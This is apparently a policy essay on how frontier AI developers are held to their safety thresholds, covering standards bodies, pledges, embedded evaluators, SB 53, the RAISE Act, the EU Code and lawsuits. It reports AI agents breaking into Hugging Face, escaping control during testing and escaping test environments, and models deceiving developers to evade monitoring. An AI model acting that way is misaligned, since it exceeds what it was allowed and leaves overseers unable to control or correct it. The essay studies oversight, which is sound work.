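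The best argument for an industry body is that developers have the computing power and most of the people who can test frontier models. They can also start now, while the government can't agree on what to do. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a body modeled on FINRA a reasonable answer to a real problem, provided its designers settle several questions first.

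Nguyen and colleagues worry most about financial conflicts of interest. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate three tasks. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would receive no money from AI companies, the companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and independent institutions, such as RAND and civil rights groups, would carry out the evaluations.

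They would also tie the companies' funding to access in one long-term agreement that covers models used only inside the company. A developer then could not quietly withdraw its models while still paying dues and advertising its membership. This would make under-measurement harder in cases like Hugging Face, where testing before release comes too late.

Their last major concern is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. They want the body to present its early results as provisional, and to certify how a company monitors its models over time instead of certifying one model on one day. That is sensible, but it weakens the body in a dispute, because a company that wants to release a model can point out that even the standards body has little confidence in the result.

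Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants to keep the government at a distance for a different reason. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A FINRA for AI would answer to an official the president could dismiss, so a developer might win approval through political favour instead of good safeguards.

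He prefers accounting as a model. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

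An AI board of this kind would write requirements, and outside auditors would check that developers met them. Gadinis notes that developers already have internal committees, safety frameworks and test reports, but no independent party confirms that they follow their procedures. His proposal would deal well with breaches. It would also prevent developers from rewriting their own thresholds, but only if the board wrote the thresholds instead of just requiring each developer to have one.

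The accounting example depends more on the law than he suggests. The club reformed because the SEC had something to withhold, and companies follow accounting standards largely because they can't sell shares to the public without audited accounts. No comparable rule makes AI developers seek an auditor's approval before a release.

Audits failed badly even with these advantages. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a body under the SEC's supervision to inspect auditors.

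Critics of the industry's plan disagree about whether it would be too weak or too powerful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making the plan compulsory. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails and argues that the dispute is over who writes them.

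Both complaints could be right. A standard might require an expensive testing department that only the three largest developers already have, while requiring nothing that those three would not have done anyway. It would then keep competitors out without making anyone safer. Representatives of smaller and open-source developers on the board, as Hassabis proposed, would make this less likely, but they would also have their own reasons to argue for lenient rules.

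A body that only American companies join also leaves out a growing part of the industry. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether Chinese developers would pay attention to an American standards body. Kahn points out that a rule for every model sold in the United States would apply to foreign companies that want American customers, but not to a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

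### The pledges of late 2026

While the three companies planned their Authority, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released another voluntary pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

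Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web. The signatories, which include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another to serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company that skips outside testing can say that testing was not appropriate, so it would be hard to prove a breach. The promise to share alerts is more useful. If a developer discovers that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, other developers can check their own environments the same day. Sharing alerts is also a small burden on the company, so it is the promise signatories are most likely to keep.

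The pledges don't address the weakness that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in the companies' own frameworks. The institute welcomes the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published, but finds that they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A second voluntary document with the same gaps adds little that an outside checker could use.

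### An international body for AI?

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Stan reports a similar call by 21 countries and the EU in September. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives discussed an international forum on standards for advanced models, possibly led by the United States. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) attributes the idea to Sam Altman.

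Proposals for an international AI body often refer to the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence. They had in mind the IAEA's inspections, which are different from its non-binding safety standards. Most countries have signed binding agreements that let IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

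AI would be harder to inspect than aircraft or enrichment plants. SiliconANGLE (2026) observes that inspectors can physically examine those, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Uranium is also difficult to make and impossible to copy, whereas a company could show an inspector one version of a model and keep a more capable one on another server.

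*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds on the ICAO model to propose an international organisation that would certify governments rather than companies. The organisation would check whether a country regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard. Other countries could then refuse imports that rely on AI from an uncertified country, much as Japan refused new flights from Thailand.

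This would give a non-binding standard the same force that ICAO's standards get from foreign governments. It would be hard to apply to the most important developers, because they are in the United States and China. Thailand needed access to the Japanese market, but few countries could refuse American AI, and their businesses would object if they tried. The arrangement would work better against a smaller country that took in careless developers.

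### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also give outside evaluators access to its work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

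OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access could expose under-measurement better than any certificate. When the final report shows only that a model scored 48%, an evaluator working inside the company may be able to learn that staff allowed the model a single attempt, and ask what it scores with ten. Evaluators may also hear about problems that never appear in a report, such as the signs OpenAI missed in May, two months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

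The agreed scope can limit what evaluators see. An organisation that OpenAI has invited to study deceptive behaviour, for example, might never see how the company tests for biological weapons. Evaluators can also lose much of their influence if publication is delayed. If they find a breach three days before a launch and publish six weeks later, the company will already have gained the customers it wanted.

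METR lacks the authority behind a bank examiner, who reports to a regulator that can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, the companies' own executives and boards decide whether to release a model, so METR can object but can't stop them. METR could also publish its objection, subject to redactions, which could still make a release much more damaging to the company. Both companies admitted the evaluators voluntarily and could later decline to renew the arrangement.

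Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's technical contact, his former colleagues may be more careful about what they tell METR.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would place examiners working under government authority inside AI companies. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The examiners would check each company against these federal thresholds instead of ones the company set for itself.

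### Which failures could each arrangement catch?

The table judges each arrangement by whether it could catch a breach, under-measurement or rewriting. For the Standards Authority, it assumes the reported plan.

| | Breach | Under-measurement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if the threshold is part of the company's procedures | Rarely, because auditors check the process | Records the change but doesn't limit it |
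| Frontier Model Forum | No | Only by improving members' methods | No |
| Government testing institutes | Partly, when they test safeguards | Yes, if the developer shares the model | No |
| Standards Authority | Probably, through accredited auditors | Depends on who tests and what they can see | Possibly, if it fixes what members' promises require |
| Paris Call | Hardly, because its terms are vague | Partly, through outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
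| Evaluators inside companies | Yes, within their scope | Yes, this is their main strength | They can report it but not prevent it |

Testing institutes and evaluators inside companies already exist, and they could make it much harder for a company to under-measure how close its models are to a safety threshold. Protection is weakest against a company rewriting its own threshold, because nearly every arrangement allows it.

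The Standards Authority could change this through one of its less noticed functions, which is to specify how developers must carry out their earlier promises. Suppose it decided that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a biological risk only if they stop 99% of dangerous requests in an independent test. If OpenAI then amended its own framework to lower its requirement to 90%, it would break the Authority's standard.

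The companies would then have to change the Authority's standard, and their success would depend on who voted. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the board, all three might find the 99% rule too expensive at the same time and relax it. Full-time members with no ties to the companies, like those on the accounting board, would be harder to persuade. They could also require several months' notice before any weaker rule took effect, so that no developer could change the standard in time for a planned launch.

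## What changes when the law holds a company to its own threshold?

A legislature can punish a company for exceeding its own safety threshold without deciding where the threshold should be. It can order the company to publish a framework and follow it, and let a public official sue if the company doesn't. California did this for frontier AI with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement, enforced self-regulation, but they wanted a public authority to approve each company's rules first, which California doesn't require.

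### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The thresholds must concern catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The developer decides which capabilities create such a risk and which safeguards are good enough.

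Another of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This could give the planned Standards Authority some legal force. If Google wrote in its framework that it would follow the Authority's rules, breaking them would violate the framework, and California could fine the company. But Google could write only that it takes such rules into account.

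A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. No one has to approve the change or accept the justification.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

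SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

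The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require audits.

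### A breach, a weak test and a rewrite

The hypothetical developer described earlier promised not to release a model that scored 60% or more on laboratory questions until outside testers had failed to get around its filters. SB 53 would treat the developer's three possible failures very differently.

If the model scores 71%, the testers get past the filters and the company still releases the model, the company has broken its framework and the state can fine it. But the fine may not deter the company. A $1 million fine would hardly change the plans of a developer that stands to gain $60 million from an early release, although a court might find several violations and bad publicity would add to the loss.

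Suppose instead that the staff gave the model one attempt at each question and no search tool, and it scored 48%. If the company promised ten attempts and a search tool in its framework, this is also a violation. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the state would have to prove that the test was inappropriate, and SB 53 gives the state no right to run its own tests on the model. The company's statement that the model was below the threshold would be false, but the company could say it made the statement in good faith.

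The company can legally rewrite its own rule. If it weakens the rule two weeks before a launch, it can wait until 16 days after the launch to publish the new text. The attorney general could argue that the old text still applied on launch day because it was the only published version, but the law doesn't settle this. The company could avoid the argument by publishing the weaker rule the day before the launch.

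### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size limits as California's law and also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the act.

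New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. The office might require companies to announce a weaker framework before using it, which would make it harder for them to rewrite a threshold just before a launch.

Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to the test records could uncover a weak test that California's attorney general may never learn about unless an employee reports it. But an annual audit could come months after a model's release.

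### Complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, which Fortune reported in February 2026, concerned whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Such a dispute matters more under the law because a court wouldn't have to accept the company's interpretation of its own framework.

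The second accusation concerned missing assessments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. OpenAI promised in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

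OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It tested these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to publish an assessment it had promised, but doesn't show that any model exceeded a threshold. Outsiders can check whether an assessment was published more easily than they can check a test result.

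Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million for 12 violations. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, so both accusations depend on the attorney general taking them up.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

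The older laws may suit this case better. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas under the older laws the state is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits, and fine it $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). An order could require OpenAI to test its models more safely, regardless of what its framework requires. Other developers could also face the claim about misleading the public. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use risks a lawsuit even if no AI law requires the safeguard.

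California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena powers has trouble finding out what happened inside a developer, and a voluntary standards body would have more trouble.

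OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab faces. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

A private non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also sued OpenAI on 29 September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The complaint relies on California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

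In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length on how dangerous AI could be, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The groups face an extra obstacle because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

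### Europe's voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the EU doesn't rely only on companies' own promises. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this requirement. Companies that decline to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how they do so.

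OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier its model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, but the Code names four dangers it must consider, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

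Signatories also give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and send it any update within five business days of confirming it. They must normally use independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

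For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company would gain €60 million by breaking its framework, the expected penalty would exceed that gain once the chance of the full fine passed 10%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the deterrent is weaker in practice, but it is still far stronger than California's.

| | California | New York | European Union |
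|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can challenge the result |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Power to stop a release under these rules | No | No | Yes |

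The EU's rules deal better than the American ones with companies that rewrite their own frameworks. If a signatory lowered its requirement for filters from 99% to 90%, it would comply with its new framework, but the Commission could still decide that the filters didn't reduce the risk enough to satisfy the Act. The Commission would need to understand the model well enough to defend that decision in court.

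### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that scores above 60% until its filters have passed an outside test, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both release models that score 71% with filters that don't work. Only the first has clearly broken its framework. Under a law like SB 53, lawyers therefore have good reason to remove numbers and firm commitments from their company's framework. The Public Citizen lawsuit gives executives a similar reason to speak less openly about danger.

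It is hard to say whether this has happened. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons it gave could plausibly explain the withdrawal without the law. OpenAI kept two frameworks, which could also limit its legal exposure if a court held that only the one it wrote for SB 53 was binding.

But legal requirements, probably including Europe's list of four dangers, also seem to have led OpenAI to promise more. The framework it published to comply with the law adds loss of control and restores manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI didn't publish the assessments that followed, but a law is less likely to encourage empty frameworks if it specifies what they must contain.

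### Should the law set a minimum?

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the US government set minimum standards for every large developer's framework. Government examiners would check whether each company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private auditors might later help check compliance, but only the government could judge the framework itself.

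ARI would address rewriting by barring regulators from accepting a lower margin of safety than before. They could still relax a technical rule if research showed that a cheaper safeguard worked as well. If a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would normally have to stop until they resolved it. The government could also halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

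In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft argues that the government should be required to test the most advanced models before their release. It also wants legal limits on AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight, and asks whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits altogether. Government testers could then catch under-measurement even at a developer that would rather not share its model. Microsoft wants the testers to build on existing industry standards, so a body like the Standards Authority would still have useful work to do.

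Both proposals would replace a less predictable practice. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases based on "unspecified criteria". A published standard and a right to go to court would protect developers as well as the public.

OpenAI has also moved toward supporting stronger state regulation. It opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, but after the Hugging Face incident it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

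Opponents worry that detailed rules will be wrong or soon out of date. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A rule can also be too specific, as a law requiring tests of single agents would have been if passed before the Hugging Face incident.

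*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledges that acting early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, but think California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports. This is a good defence of a modest first law, but it is weaker if companies can withhold the most useful evidence, as California says OpenAI has done.

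Rules may also entrench the largest companies. A developer with thousands of staff can get through a month of government testing more easily than a start-up that needs to sell its first model. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by limiting its main duties to companies with over $500 million in revenue. ARI's blueprint would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training, which a well-funded start-up could do before it earned much. Microsoft, which sells AI itself, can better afford compulsory testing than most smaller competitors.

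The argument about China is mainly an objection to delay and to having many different state laws. Trump claimed in November 2025 that China would "easily catch" the United States in AI without a single federal standard. Publishing a framework and reporting accidents take a large developer little time, so the argument is weak against SB 53. It is stronger against compulsory testing, which could delay every major release. The length of the delay would depend on whether officials can test a model while the company prepares to launch it, and on whether they have enough experts to finish on time.
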